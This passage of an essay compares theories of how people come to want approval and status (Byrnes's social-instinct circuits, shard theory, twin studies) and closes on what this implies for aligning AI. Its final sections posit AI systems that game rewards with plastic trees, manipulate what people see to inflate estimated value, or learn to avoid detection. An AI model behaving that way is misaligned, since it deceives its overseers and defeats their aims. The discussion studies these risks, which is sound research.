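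One reader objected that approval reward doesn't explain why people began punishing norm-breakers. Punishing a liar wins approval only if others already see punishment as a sign that you value honesty. Byrnes replied that people first become angry for non-social reasons, for instance when a sister's choice of restaurant spoils their evening. Everyone then learns that anger shows what a person cares about, and can use anger to win approval. This is plausible, but the anger is not part of the original circuit.

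Approval is also only part of social standing. Status researchers distinguish prestige, which rests on admiration, from dominance, which rests on fear. Byrnes proposes a parallel circuit for dominance that would make other people's fear or submission rewarding.

### Rats that free other rats

Byrnes cites rat experiments as evidence that other animals may also care how their companions feel. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues trapped a rat in a tube that a second rat could open from outside. Seventeen of the 23 free rats learned to open it, after about seven sessions on average. In a maze experiment by Cristina Márquez and colleagues (2015), rats tended to choose the arm that gave food to a partner as well as to themselves, but this depended on the partner showing that it wanted food.

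Later work suggests that rats help selectively. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014) found that rats freed strangers of their own strain as readily as cagemates. They freed strangers of another strain only if they had lived with a rat of that strain, and living with one was enough. Rats fostered from birth by another strain helped strangers of the foster strain but not of their own.

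This is what we would expect if rats had a friend-or-enemy variable that depended on experience. But a rat might open the tube because it wants company, not because it cares how the trapped rat feels. *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019) found that rats opened the door faster and more often when the tube held a cagemate than when it was empty, which fits both explanations. *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats* says the basic effect is reliable across laboratories but its mechanism is debated.

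A more recent experiment, *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (2026), tried to remove the reward of contact by having the trapped rat escape into an area behind a clear, perforated divider. Five of 8 rats still regularly freed a cagemate, and 4 of 8 freed a stranger of another strain. A wish to touch the other rat can't easily explain this, although the rats could still see and smell each other. But the rats showed no sign of preferring familiar strains, and it was this preference that made the earlier findings look like evidence of a friend-or-enemy variable. With only eight rats in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

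Even if rats respond to each other's distress, the response need not involve their own feeling-concepts. Byrnes points out that rats might squeak in a certain way when they are happy, and that an innate circuit could make hearing that squeak rewarding. He also found no evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, although the other half of his circuit would predict that they do.

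Research on fear in rats bears more directly on the proposed overlap. Maria Carrillo and colleagues (2019) found neurons in the rat's cingulate cortex that responded both when the rat received a shock and when it saw another rat receive one. When the researchers suppressed activity in this area, rats froze less when they saw another rat in distress. Piray Atsak and colleagues (2011) had found that rats froze when they saw this only if they had been shocked themselves. These results fit a predictor trained on the animal's own experience. Byrnes had also suggested that the predictor might be in the cingulate cortex, among other places. But neither team tested whether the rat's brain marks the feeling as another rat's, or whether learning stops when it does.

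### Do "she is happy" and "I am happy" overlap enough?

One reader of Byrnes's essay doubted that the mechanism could work in people, because feeling happy is very different from thinking about happiness. The thought "she is happy" may resemble the thought "I am happy" without resembling the feeling. If the thought and the feeling have little in common, the predictor might miss other people's happiness or respond to unrelated thoughts.

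Byrnes compares thinking about feelings to thinking about juggling. "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are different thoughts, but both use the concept of juggling, which is why people can apply what they know about themselves to others. A person learns from their own experience that a certain feeling goes with certain outward signs and situations, and can later infer that feeling from the same signs and situations in someone else.

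Brain scans provide mixed evidence. Tania Singer and colleagues (2004) scanned women while they or their partners received painful shocks. Parts of the insula and cingulate cortex responded in both cases, even though the women learned of their partners' shocks from a coloured signal and did not see their faces. But when Anjali Krishnan and colleagues (2016) compared finer patterns of activity, the pattern that tracked people's own pain did not respond to pictures of other people's injuries. The overlap may therefore be smaller than the earlier study suggested. Byrnes's proposal requires only enough overlap for a predictor to use, and neither study could measure that.

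### Could faces and voices explain it instead?

The same reader suggested a simpler mechanism, in which innate circuits recognise smiles, frowns and very brief facial expressions. Byrnes replied that if such expressions regularly triggered strong reactions, people would learn to notice them consciously, as they do with spiders and balls flying at their faces. He also said that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

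The second claim fits Bedny and colleagues' scans of blind adults, but it is only partly right. People can develop socially without seeing faces, but faces evidently help. Blind children often take longer to understand that other people can have false beliefs, and Rachel Brown, Peter Hobson and colleagues (1997) found more autistic-like behaviour among children blind from birth than among comparable sighted children.

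Blind people hear laughter, crying and tone of voice, so their social abilities don't rule out innate detectors for emotional sounds. Such a detector could train a learned predictor, as in proxy matching. Whenever somebody laughs or speaks warmly, a child's brain would label a concept such as "she is pleased with me", and the predictor could later respond to a written compliment. This would explain much of what Byrnes's theory explains, without the brain having to use a person's own feelings as a model.

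People born unable to feel pain can help compare the two explanations, because no predictor in their brains can have learned from their own pain. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) showed such patients videos of injuries in which the victims' reactions could not be seen or heard. The patients judged the injuries less painful and found them less upsetting than other people did. But they judged pain from facial expressions about as well as anyone else. The first result fits Byrnes's theory, while the second suggests that faces provide information in some other way. The comparison isn't decisive, because the patients had felt other kinds of distress and had heard a lot about pain.

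### Why not just imagine that everyone is happy?

If thoughts of other people's pleasure are rewarding, one might expect people to deceive themselves. Someone could believe that Sally is happy, or that she admires them, and get the reward without doing anything for her.

Byrnes answers that people can't choose their beliefs so freely, because evidence constrains their world models. For instance, someone sitting at a desk in Boston can't just decide to believe they are scuba-diving off Madagascar. People can still influence their beliefs indirectly, through what they attend to and which excuses they look for, and sometimes they convince themselves that an unhappy friend is fine.

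A harder question is why merely wishing that Sally were happy doesn't trigger the circuit. Byrnes doesn't think the wish overlaps in the right way with the belief that she is, but he declined to explain why because he doesn't want to discuss the relevant details of brain algorithms publicly, so nobody else can assess that part of his answer. His account of pride also implies that imagined approval gives some reward. For the theory to work, that reward must be strong enough to sustain a habit but too weak to replace real approval. This is plausible, since imagined food can also be appealing without satisfying hunger, but the theory doesn't yet specify how large the difference should be.

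### Was the theory built to fit the brain model?

Byrnes believes in transient empathetic simulations partly because he feels proudest at the exact moment when he imagines a friend being impressed. He also can't think of another way to build most social instincts if he is right that the cortex learns from scratch and innate drives belong to the Steering Subsystem. He concedes that someone could instead conclude that his model of the brain is wrong.

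The strength of the argument from elimination depends on how complete the list of alternatives is. Tooby and colleagues would add a minimal innate concept of approval, and detectors for emotional sounds are another possibility. But Byrnes designed the theory to explain more than approval. The same few components also explain compassion, spite and some kinds of indifference, which would be surprising if he had invented a mechanism for each.

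This breadth becomes a weakness if the theory can explain any observation. After Byrnes answered questions about envy, guilt and compassion for enemies, one reader remarked that he seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went along. The model is flexible enough to fit different accounts of envy. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* uses envy as a simplified example of a reaction to someone else's happiness, but Byrnes now regards it as a kind of frustrated craving that isn't specifically social. He acknowledged the risk of devising explanations after the fact and described many of his answers as early brainstorming.

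The reader proposed experiments, including one on stage fright, which should increase with the number of people looking at the speaker. Byrnes doubted that such experiments would settle anything. If nervous speakers looked at the audience's eyes more often, he could say that eye contact causes stage fright, and if they looked less often, that they were avoiding it. This criticism is fair for a study that only measures where speakers look, but an experiment that controlled how many listeners looked back would avoid the problem. However, other theories also predict that being watched makes people nervous.

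Byrnes expects better evidence to come from studying the brain directly. He suggests finding an innate face detector and tracing its outputs to identify the neurons that produce the flag. He also hopes for a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which he thinks researchers could produce within years. The May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still offers only guesses about where most of the components are.

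If researchers found candidate neurons for the flag, they could silence them while an animal watched a companion in distress. On Byrnes's theory, the animal should still react normally to its own pain but respond less to its companion's. If researchers instead stopped the flag from blocking learning, the animal's response to its companion's distress should fade gradually with experience, as in the tofu example.

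## Are high-level desires innate at all?

Byrnes designed his circuit to explain how people could want approval without having learned to. If people learn this desire in the ordinary way, the genome doesn't need such a circuit. In September 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope defended the more general view that people learn such desires, and called it shard theory. They think the genome supplies simple rewards and learning rules, perhaps with a few biases in attention, and that these lead people to develop desires such as love of family or concern for their standing.

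### From juice to a friend

Like Byrnes, Turner and Pope assume that most of the brain learns from scratch, by predicting its input and from reward. In their main example, a baby drinks juice and the sugar triggers an innate reward. The brain then strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came just before the reward, a process called credit assignment. If the baby had just grabbed a pouch of juice, it becomes more likely to grab one in similar circumstances. Later it learns to turn round and look for the pouch, and later still to think about where the pouch might be.

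Together, these tendencies form a "shard", an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and certain situations activate. When several shards are active at once, they compete to determine what the person does. Turner and Pope think most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does, and they don't regard shards as little agents inside the brain.

Caring about a person could begin in a similar way. Suppose a baby's father usually feeds and cuddles it. Thoughts of him often come just before food and warmth, so credit assignment strengthens the baby's tendency to look for him. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, gives an example that could come later in life. Someone sees a friend smile, which is rewarding, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile,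 such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts involve the learned concept of the friend. The person may eventually choose a plan because it would make the friend happy, even if they won't be there to see the smile.

Credit goes to whichever concepts are active, wherever they are in the brain, which avoids Turner's inaccessibility problem. But the example still includes a social reward. If smiles are innately rewarding, the genome has already made one sign of approval desirable, and the remaining dispute is about how much more it specifies.

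It is also unclear why the person should keep caring about happiness they never see. Unseen happiness brings no smile, so a brain that keeps learning from reward might learn to ignore it, like the child who finds out that feta isn't tofu. Byrnes thinks that people's desires keep adjusting to their current rewards, and that childhood lessons rarely get stuck. He points out that cultures change, and that adults often slip back into childhood roles when visiting family. He treats lasting childhood phobias as exceptions.

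In May 2025 Byrnes derived from this the rule that people want to do something only if it regularly leads to an innate reward within a second or so, or if they are consciously doing it for the sake of something else, as when someone goes upstairs to get a sweater. People enjoy admiration without thinking about its long-term benefits, so by this rule admiration must lead directly to an innate reward. The argument is valid, but Byrnes bases the rule on his theory of how the brain learns, so people who reject that theory have little reason to accept the rule.

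*Shard Theory: is it true for humans?* (2024) instead criticizes shard theory for resembling conditioning and neglecting top-down influences on what people value. For example, a child who hears that a neighbour is a thief may come to dislike him without having had a bad experience with him. One commenter on shard theory argued that people acquire most of their values through language, and that innate drives only anchor the process.

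Byrnes agrees with Turner and Pope about most individual desires. He likes the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, and doesn't think he has a gene for either. But he disagrees with their description of the innate reward circuitry as "crude". He guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes. They therefore disagree about whether those lines include anything about other people's regard.

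### Testing the wish for status

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviews research from several social sciences and concludes that the desire for status is fundamental. It defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems useful to them. Status differs from power, which can force people to comply, and from belonging, since a group can like someone without looking up to them. According to the review, people watch for threats to their status, prefer groups in which they would rank higher, and seem to be happier and healthier when others respect them.

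Some psychologists disagree, and several well-known lists of basic human motives leave status out. Critics can also point out that wealth and power do not strongly predict happiness. Anderson and colleagues reply that wealth and power are not the same as status. For instance, a rich person's money will not win deference from equally rich neighbours.

But a fundamental motive doesn't have to be innate. Anderson and colleagues give an evolutionary reason to expect the desire for status, but also one that doesn't depend on evolution. Status differences seem to emerge in every human group, and people with high status get more attention, more influence and better access to scarce resources. Almost anyone could learn to want status from these rewards. The review is therefore good evidence that the desire develops reliably, but it doesn't settle whether the genome specifies it.

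Byrnes thinks the genome does encode high-level desires. Besides the arguments from universality and variation, he cites how early in life people start to seek status and how hard they find it to stop caring about status. These arguments suggest five tests that might separate an innate desire from one that nearly everyone learns: whether it appears early, exists in every culture, persists when it brings no benefit, is absent in some otherwise normal people, and is heritable.

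**Early onset.** Sara Botto and Philippe Rochat (2018) found that two-year-olds changed how they played with a remote-controlled toy depending on whether an adult was watching and what she had said she liked. Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2012) found that five-year-olds shared more and stole less when another child could see them, whereas chimpanzees behaved the same way whether or not another chimpanzee was watching. But these children were old enough to have learned that other people's opinions matter. As one of Byrnes's readers pointed out, small children depend on others for survival and see social cues from the start. A late start would not prove that the desire is learned either, since sexual desire increases at puberty for largely biological reasons.

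**Presence across cultures.** Anderson and colleagues found that status mattered to people across cultures, ages, genders and personalities. But a desire found everywhere could still be learned, if people's circumstances are similar enough. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that hunters in every society throw their spears pointed end first, which nobody would attribute to a gene. A desire could also be innate even if behaviour differs between cultures. In *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, Nettle and Heintz criticise the assumption that evolved minds should produce similar cultures. They argue that evolved psychological mechanisms are useful because they respond to local conditions, so the same mechanism can produce different behaviour in different places.

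**Persistence without benefit.** People work for prestige on internet forums where nobody knows their name, and some care how others will remember them after their death. Bernardo Huberman and colleagues (2004) found that people would give up some of their expected winnings in a game for a better chance of public recognition that carried no money. So people probably don't want status only as a deliberate means to something else. But a learned desire can also outlast its original purpose, as in the psychologist Gordon Allport's example of a retired sailor who still longs for the sea. To tell whether the desire for status is innate or learned, researchers would have to follow people for whom approval had stopped bringing other rewards, and see whether the desire faded.

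*Striving for superiority* adds that people want more respect than others get. In an experiment with 226 participants, people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone did. This also fits either view, since top positions bring privileges because few people hold them, and experience could teach people to want to outrank others. Byrnes's circuit for approval does not directly predict the result, because other people's pleasure in you should feel just as good when they admire someone else equally.

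**Selective absence.** If one desire is missing in people whose other desires and abilities are normal, it may depend on its own mechanism. Replying to a reader of *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes suggested that the drive for approval is very weak in one common type of sociopath. Such people may still seek dominance, which he attributes to a different drive. Keise Izuma and colleagues (2011) found that non-autistic adults donated to charity more often when somebody was watching, but a small group of autistic adults didn't. An observer did affect the autistic adults' performance on a task unrelated to reputation.

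This is some evidence that concern for reputation has its own mechanism. But that mechanism may be one for learning about other people's opinions, without which the desire couldn't develop. Dyslexia shows why a selective deficit doesn't imply an innate skill. Some people with normal intelligence and good eyesight have great difficulty reading, and the condition runs in families, but people invented writing only a few thousand years ago and everyone has to learn to read.

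### Does heritability show that values are innate?

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used behaviour genetics to criticise shard theory. He accused Turner and Pope of reviving the "blank slate" and argued that the heritability of values contradicts their assumption that genes supply only simple rewards.

Heritability is the proportion of the differences between people, in a particular population, that goes with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If *r*ᵢ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and *r*₍f₎ the correlation between fraternal twins, then a simple estimate is

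heritability = 2 × (*r*ᵢ − *r*₍f₎)

shared environment = 2*r*₍f₎ − *r*ᵢ

If identical twins correlate at 0.5 on a trait and fraternal twins at 0.3, heritability is 40 per cent. The shared environment, meaning the non-genetic influences that make children in the same home alike, accounts for another 10 per cent of the variation. The remaining half comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

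The largest study Miller cites is by Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015), who combined 2,748 publications covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, though many pairs appeared in several studies. They found an average heritability of 49 per cent. Miller describes the effect of the shared environment as typically negligible, but Polderman and colleagues found that it averaged about 17 per cent. Tena Vukasović and Denis Bratko (2015) reviewed 134 studies of personality and found an average heritability of 40 per cent.

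Studies of values give similar figures. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2014) analysed political attitudes in over 12,000 twin pairs from five democracies and found that genes accounted for about 40 per cent of the differences. The closest figures for status come from a Norwegian twin study by Thomas Kleppestø and colleagues (2019), which estimated heritability at 37 per cent for wanting some groups to dominate others and 24 per cent for preferring inequality between groups. But these are attitudes to groups, and someone who wants admiration from friends may hold neither.

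Evidence from DNA suggests that many genes are involved, each with a tiny effect. Hatemi and colleagues also searched the genomes of several thousand people and found no single variant reliably associated with political ideology. Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues (2019) studied over a million people and found 99 places in the genome associated with how willing people say they are to take risks. A score that combined the effects of variants across the genome predicted only about 1.6 per cent of the variation in that willingness.

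Miller also argues that under shard theory, heritability should fall as people gain experience, whereas it often rises. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006) followed twins whose parents rated the children's kindness and helpfulness. Genes accounted for 32 per cent of the differences at age two and 61 per cent at age seven, while the contribution of the twins' shared environment fell from 47 per cent to 3 per cent.

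### How a learned value can be heritable

Pope replied that he had never doubted that values were heritable. He guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, which is close to Polderman and colleagues' average. He said that shard theory is about how genes can influence values, and that it rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

Turner compares values to mathematical ability. Mathematical ability is heritable, but evolution did not select people for it, and he doubts that the genome contains any mathematics. Genes might instead affect the learning speed or initial wiring of the brain regions that later handle mathematics. He expects similar explanations for the heritability of people's biases.

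The strength of a reward could have the same effect. Suppose that nobody is born wanting approval, but that everyone finds smiles rewarding and learns to want approval from the smiles they receive. Let *g* be the strength of the reward for a smile, which depends on genes, and *s* the number of smiles a child receives, which depends on upbringing. If the strength of the learned desire is

*V* = *g* × *s*, so that log *V* = log *g* + log *s*

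and the two terms vary equally and independently, then log *V* will have a heritability of 50 per cent. A twin study would give the same result if the genome specified the desire for approval directly and genes and upbringing had equal effects on its strength.

Heritability can be close to zero for a trait that the genome clearly specifies. Nearly everyone develops five fingers on each hand, and most adults with fewer lost them in accidents, so genetic differences explain little of the variation in how many fingers adults have. The heritability of a concern with status would also be close to zero if everyone had the same genes for it.

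Byrnes was not surprised that heritability increases with age. He imagines Alice, whose innate rewards make her receptive to authoritarian ideas but who never encounters any as a child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more widely, so she is more likely to discover ideas that appeal to her. He can also explain why parents have little lasting effect. In *Social drives 1*, he stresses that a reward is a signal in the brain, so even cheese is not itself a reward. Parents can withhold dessert, but they can't see their child's thoughts, let alone reward the obedient ones. A child who finds defiance rewarding may get that reward hundreds of times a day.

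The weak influence of the shared home is more of a problem for the idea that rewards in early childhood fix people's values. If early rewards did this, children who grow up together should have more similar values than they do, unless their parents treat them very differently. Behaviour genetics therefore gives some support to Byrnes's view that desires keep adjusting, but it does not show whether the rewards behind them are simple or specifically social.

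Another of Miller's objections doesn't depend on heritability. Turner and Pope had written that the genome can't "scan" a brain to find the concept of death. Miller answered that the genome doesn't scan a heart or a spine either, yet natural selection produces both. Genes that happen to build a better version spread, whether or not anyone can trace the developmental steps. This is true, but heart cells, unlike neurons, don't come to represent things through experience. One commenter contrasted the blink reflex, which babies have at birth, with the desire for dollar bills. Selection may favour an outcome without giving the genome a direct way to produce it.

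Miller and Turner also meant different things by "fear of death". Miller counted any adaptation that helps an animal avoid dying, including a jumping spider's backward-facing eyes. Turner meant a circuit that responds to the thought of death. They eventually agreed on most points, though Miller remained wary of using arguments about neural wiring to set limits on what evolution can do.

### Fearing death without a drive to fear it

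Some desires may need neither a dedicated circuit nor a long history of rewards. Almost anyone who wants to achieve something has a reason to stay alive, have some money and keep other people's cooperation. AI researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate ones.

Cannell uses a version of this idea to explain the fear of death. He thinks that the brain has a general drive for "empowerment", which roughly means keeping one's options open. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed a mathematical definition in 2005. In the simplest case, where every action has a certain outcome,

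empowerment = log₂(number of different states the agent can reach in a given number of steps)

Someone who can reach eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits. Locking them in a room where they can reach only two reduces it to 1 bit. A dead person can't change anything, so only one state is possible and their empowerment is zero. According to Cannell, people learn about death from others and find it terrifying as soon as they understand it, because their world model predicts that death will leave them no options. The genome needs to specify the drive for empowerment, but not the concept of death.

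This would explain why children seem to fear death only after learning what it is. Miller objected that many animals have elaborate ways of avoiding starvation, accidents and predators. Cannell accepts that people have some innate fears, such as a fear of heights, but he was talking about the conscious fear of death, which applies to dangers no ancestor ever met. His explanation is plausible for that fear, though he offers no direct evidence that the brain computes anything like empowerment. People who knowingly die for their children must have other desires that can outweigh their fear of death.

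Status keeps options open too, because it brings influence and help. But this doesn't explain why anyone would want admiration that can't help them, especially after their death. Even if something is useful as a means to other goals, evolution may have made people want it for its own sake. Byrnes gives curiosity and play as examples. A perfectly rational agent could work out when exploring would be useful, but people and animals often explore because they enjoy it.

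### What would separate the two views

If people have an innate reward for others' approval, it should be possible in principle to disable that reward in an adult without affecting the pleasure of food, warmth or touch. Byrnes would then expect the person's desire for approval to fade gradually, even though they still remembered what approval had once brought them. If people instead learn to want approval through those simpler rewards, only damage to their understanding of other people should be able to remove the desire while leaving those pleasures intact.

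The views also differ on how upbringing should affect these desires. If people learn a desire from other rewards, it should be weak in those who have received few such rewards through other people's attention. Many children who spent their early years in Romanian orphanages, where staff had little time for them, were unusually friendly to strangers after British families adopted them. This is hard to explain if children simply want attention in proportion to the rewards it has brought them. But friendliness is not the same as wanting respect, and the children may have learned to approach strangers because the care they did receive came from a changing series of adults.

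To explore what evolution can't do, Turner imagines adult frogs that have learned to recognise a dangerous undercurrent from indirect signs, although nothing they can sense reliably marks it. Evolution could make the frogs avoid the undercurrent if the genome could attach fear directly to learned concepts. Otherwise, they might keep swimming into it even though they recognise the danger. Turner warns that researchers are unlikely to notice such failures because they tend to study the dangers that animals do avoid.

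Current evidence suggests that the pleasure of sugar and warmth is innate and the desire for money is learned. Love of family seems to be a mixture, since the response to cues such as growing up together may be innate, but each child has to learn who their relatives are. The conscious fear of death probably needs no special circuit, though some of the fears that contribute to it are innate.

It is harder to tell whether the desire for fairness is innate. People do much better on a logic puzzle when it is about rule-breaking than when it uses arbitrary symbols, and Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that this is because people have an innate ability to detect cheats. In one version, people must decide which cards to turn over to check that everyone drinking alcohol is over 18. Byrnes thinks people do well because the rule already makes sense to them, and predicts that they would do equally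 well with a rule against touching hot stoves, which involves no cheating. One of his readers tried this on an OpenAI language model from 2022, which failed the abstract puzzle all ten times but solved the stove version nine times out of ten. This informal test shows that the pattern can arise in a system with no innate cheat detector, but it doesn't show how people solve the puzzle.

Two parts of fairness seem to develop differently in children. Peter Blake and colleagues (2015) offered pairs of children in seven societies unequal shares of sweets, and one child in each pair could accept or reject the offer for both. In every society, the deciding children came to reject offers that gave them less than their partner. Only in Canada, the United States and Uganda did older children also reject offers that gave them more. The dislike of getting less may therefore have an innate source, perhaps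 a concern for social status, whereas the dislike of getting more seems to depend more on local norms.

The evidence leans towards some innate social reward behind the desire for status, mainly because people want admiration even when it brings them nothing else, and because concern for reputation can be selectively weak. An innate reward for smiles and friendly voices might be enough, if people can learn the rest from it. They would still have to learn what earns respect in their group. As Anderson and colleagues point out, a sports team values athletic ability that would matter much less to a team of engineers.

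## Does the lesson carry over from genomes to AI designers?

If an innate reward for smiles and friendly voices can grow into a lasting concern for social standing, an engineer might hope to reward an AI for a few simple signals and let it learn the rest. Whether this could work depends on how closely the engineer's problem resembles the genome's.

In Turner's example, engineers want an AI to value trees, but no sensor detects trees directly, and cameras only measure light. If the engineers give the AI a reward of 1 for every tree that appears on camera, a plastic tree earns as much as a living one. Suppose a living tree takes 10 units of effort to grow, a plastic one takes 1 unit to make, and the AI has 100 units. It can earn a reward of 10 from living trees or 100 from plastic ones. The engineers need to give it a goal about trees themselves, which the AI represents in its world model but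 never measures directly.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Most of the things people value are latent variables, which a model infers from data but never observes. For instance, we infer happiness from a smile, which may actually be a grimace. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* points out that no data could give us another person's inner experience of happiness. Yet people care about the happiness itself, not only their estimate of it. For example, they hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is happy, even if they will never find out.

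Let *X* be everything in a person's world model, *D* the data they have received, and *u*(*X*) how good they consider that state of the world to be. The most they can calculate is

estimated value = E[*u*(*X*) | *D*]

which is the average of *u*(*X*) over the possibilities that *D* leaves open, weighted by their probabilities. But the person wants *u*(*X*) itself to be high. An AI that sets out to raise the estimate can do so by improving the world or by controlling what the person sees.

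Wentworth imagines an AI that asks someone to rank possible worlds based on pictures of them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person ranks those worlds low if mass graves appear in news broadcasts, but otherwise doesn't notice the killing. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

Having people rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures doesn't help much, because they can't work out all the consequences of an action and their beliefs about the world may be wrong. Some actions may not fit into their world model, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval scholar's. If the AI instead inferred people's values from their behaviour, it couldn't learn how much most people value the happiness of a particular stranger on another continent, because they will never do anything that affects that stranger.

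Some latent variables in a person's world model correspond to nothing in the world. A person may want ghosts to be happy, and it is unclear what an AI should do about that if there are no ghosts. Trees are easier, because examining one tree tells you something about others, and Wentworth thinks that even an alien with a very different world model could recognise the pattern. But the AI still has to choose which world model to use. If it adopts the person's, it also adopts their mistakes, and a better one may not contain some of the things the person values.

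This problem differs from inaccessibility. Turner asks where in an AI the concept of a tree will form, whereas Wentworth asks what a person's concept of a tree corresponds to, either in the world or in the AI's model. Evolution didn't have to match anyone's concept, so the details of a gosling's concept of its mother didn't matter as long as it kept the gosling close to a goose. But engineers have a particular concept in mind, and an AI that valued something slightly different might do things they would hate.

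### The argument from human values

Human values can still seem encouraging to an engineer. The argument for optimism, which extends Turner's reasoning about love of family, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People reliably come to care about some things that only their learned world models represent.
2. Evolution, which has no foresight, brought this about with simple signals.
3. Engineers can use similar signals.
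4. Engineers can therefore make an AI care about things that only its world model represents.

People's concern for others is reliable only in a loose sense. Its strength varies greatly, it is nearly absent in some psychopaths, and most people care much more about their families than about strangers. This variation doesn't refute the claim that people reliably come to care about others, but it makes the claim less useful for AI design, because an engineer would not be satisfied with an AI that cared about human welfare as unevenly as people do.

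The signals also probably weren't enough by themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares moral development to the way some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather. Cold is a simple signal, but it thickens fur only in an animal with the machinery to respond to it. That machinery has to be more complicated than what an animal would need to grow thick fur in all weather. If children respond to praise and punishment in a similar way, an engineer who gave an AI the same praise and punishment might get a very different result.

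The writer Scott Alexander raised the case of a child whose parents punish them for stealing. The child could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", since both rules fit the punishments. Most children seem to acquire at least some real aversion to stealing. Alexander suggested that a five-year-old might try both rules, get caught anyway, and settle on never stealing. If so, an AI that was good at avoiding detection might learn the wrong rule. Yudkowsky thinks that evolution has supplied many of the components from which the aversion develops, in which case an AI without those components might not develop it at all.

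Could engineers supply the components? Yudkowsky estimates that about 7.5 megabytes of the genome specify the brain's wiring. He assumes that 90 per cent of the genome's 750 megabytes is junk and that a tenth of the rest concerns the brain. He thinks this information reflects the conditions in which our ancestors lived, including a long contest between deceivers and those who tried to detect them, and he doesn't expect training a large network to reproduce this information. Alexander asked why researchers couldn't find out how evolution produced human morality and build an AI in the same way.

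Byrnes found Yudkowsky's negative answer confusing. Byrnes thinks those megabytes mostly contain learning rules, the large-scale layout of the brain and a reward function, the kinds of things AI engineers already write in code. He has the better argument on this point, because engineers can copy a mechanism they understand without repeating evolution. But nobody yet understands the mechanism behind human social desires well enough to write it down. Byrnes's proposal also relies on innate signals for pain and pleasure, so an engineer would have to give an AI counterparts to these before the rest of the circuit could work.

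### Did evolution fail?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares use human evolution to warn that current training methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour during training. Natural selection favoured one outcome, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on by reproducing and by helping its relatives reproduce. Yet people hardly ever pursue genetic fitness itself. They want sex, food, friends and children, and many use contraception.

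One reason humans have no innate drive for genetic fitness is that our ancestors had no concept of it for a drive to attach to. Yudkowsky adds that a mutation could much more easily make an animal dislike rotten food than make it both want to maximise its fitness and know that rotten food would reduce that fitness. Byrnes points out that an organism's fitness can be observed only after the organism dies. No short-term predictor could learn from a label that arrives so late.

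Human evolution is good evidence that selecting for one thing can produce creatures that want something else. It is weaker evidence that a learner can't be made to want something it already has a concept of, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to link to a drive.

### Did it succeed with social status?

Eli Tyre gives a more hopeful example in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2024). The signs of high status vary widely between cultures, but people learn to recognise them wherever they grow up. Many people spend decades on careers that didn't exist when our ancestors evolved, partly to win prestige. People have kept this drive for status even as they gained new abilities, which fits Patel's suggestion to Sutskever that old emotions still direct modern minds.

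Tyre contrasts the desire for status with male sexual desire. A man who finds a woman attractive doesn't usually stop when he learns that she is infertile, so he seems to desire visible signs of fertility rather than fertility itself. Tyre can't find a similar list of visible signs for status. People seek prestige on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face, so they can't just be after friendly looks. He concludes that evolution can turn a learned, abstract concept into a long-term goal, and that people then use their full intelligence to pursue it.

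The essay drew a lot of criticism, and Tyre later called it badly written. In his restatement, he accepts that evolution didn't align people with genetic fitness, and says his example doesn't show that alignment is easy. He disputes only the claim that, because evolution has to work through things close to the senses, it could never have given people an abstract goal.

Tyre acknowledged in a footnote that he may be defining the target after seeing the result, since a desire for status was not a goal set before evolution produced it. One commenter argued that an AI that comes to want paperclips is an alignment success only if somebody chose paperclips in advance. A reviewer of the essay suggested that people may have formed the concept of human status by observing what people strive for, which would explain why the concept matches what they want. When the reviewer learned that being groomed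 is a mark of status in some primates, he didn't start looking for opportunities to be groomed.

Byrnes doubts that the desire for status has to involve a single concept of status. He imagines a boy called Bob, who wants to sit with the cool kids at lunch and dreams at dinner of becoming a film star. An observer would call both desires status-seeking, but Bob might never have connected them. An innate circuit could make each prospect attractive separately. Tyre replied that people seek prestige in such varied circumstances that some implicit concept probably guides their planning. Bob's behaviour fits both explanations, so researchers would have to find out whether the same representation is active in his brain on both occasions.

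Byrnes also offers an explanation for the internet forums in a comment on Tyre's essay. He says the reward for approval probably has to begin with people meeting in person, and then spreads to situations with a similar meaning, such as getting praise online. Because this relies on the overlap between thoughts of one's own happiness and of other people's, he thinks evolution could not have done the same for an arbitrary concept such as genetic fitness. If he is right, the example gives an engineer less reason to hope that an AI can be made to value something unconnected to its innate signals.

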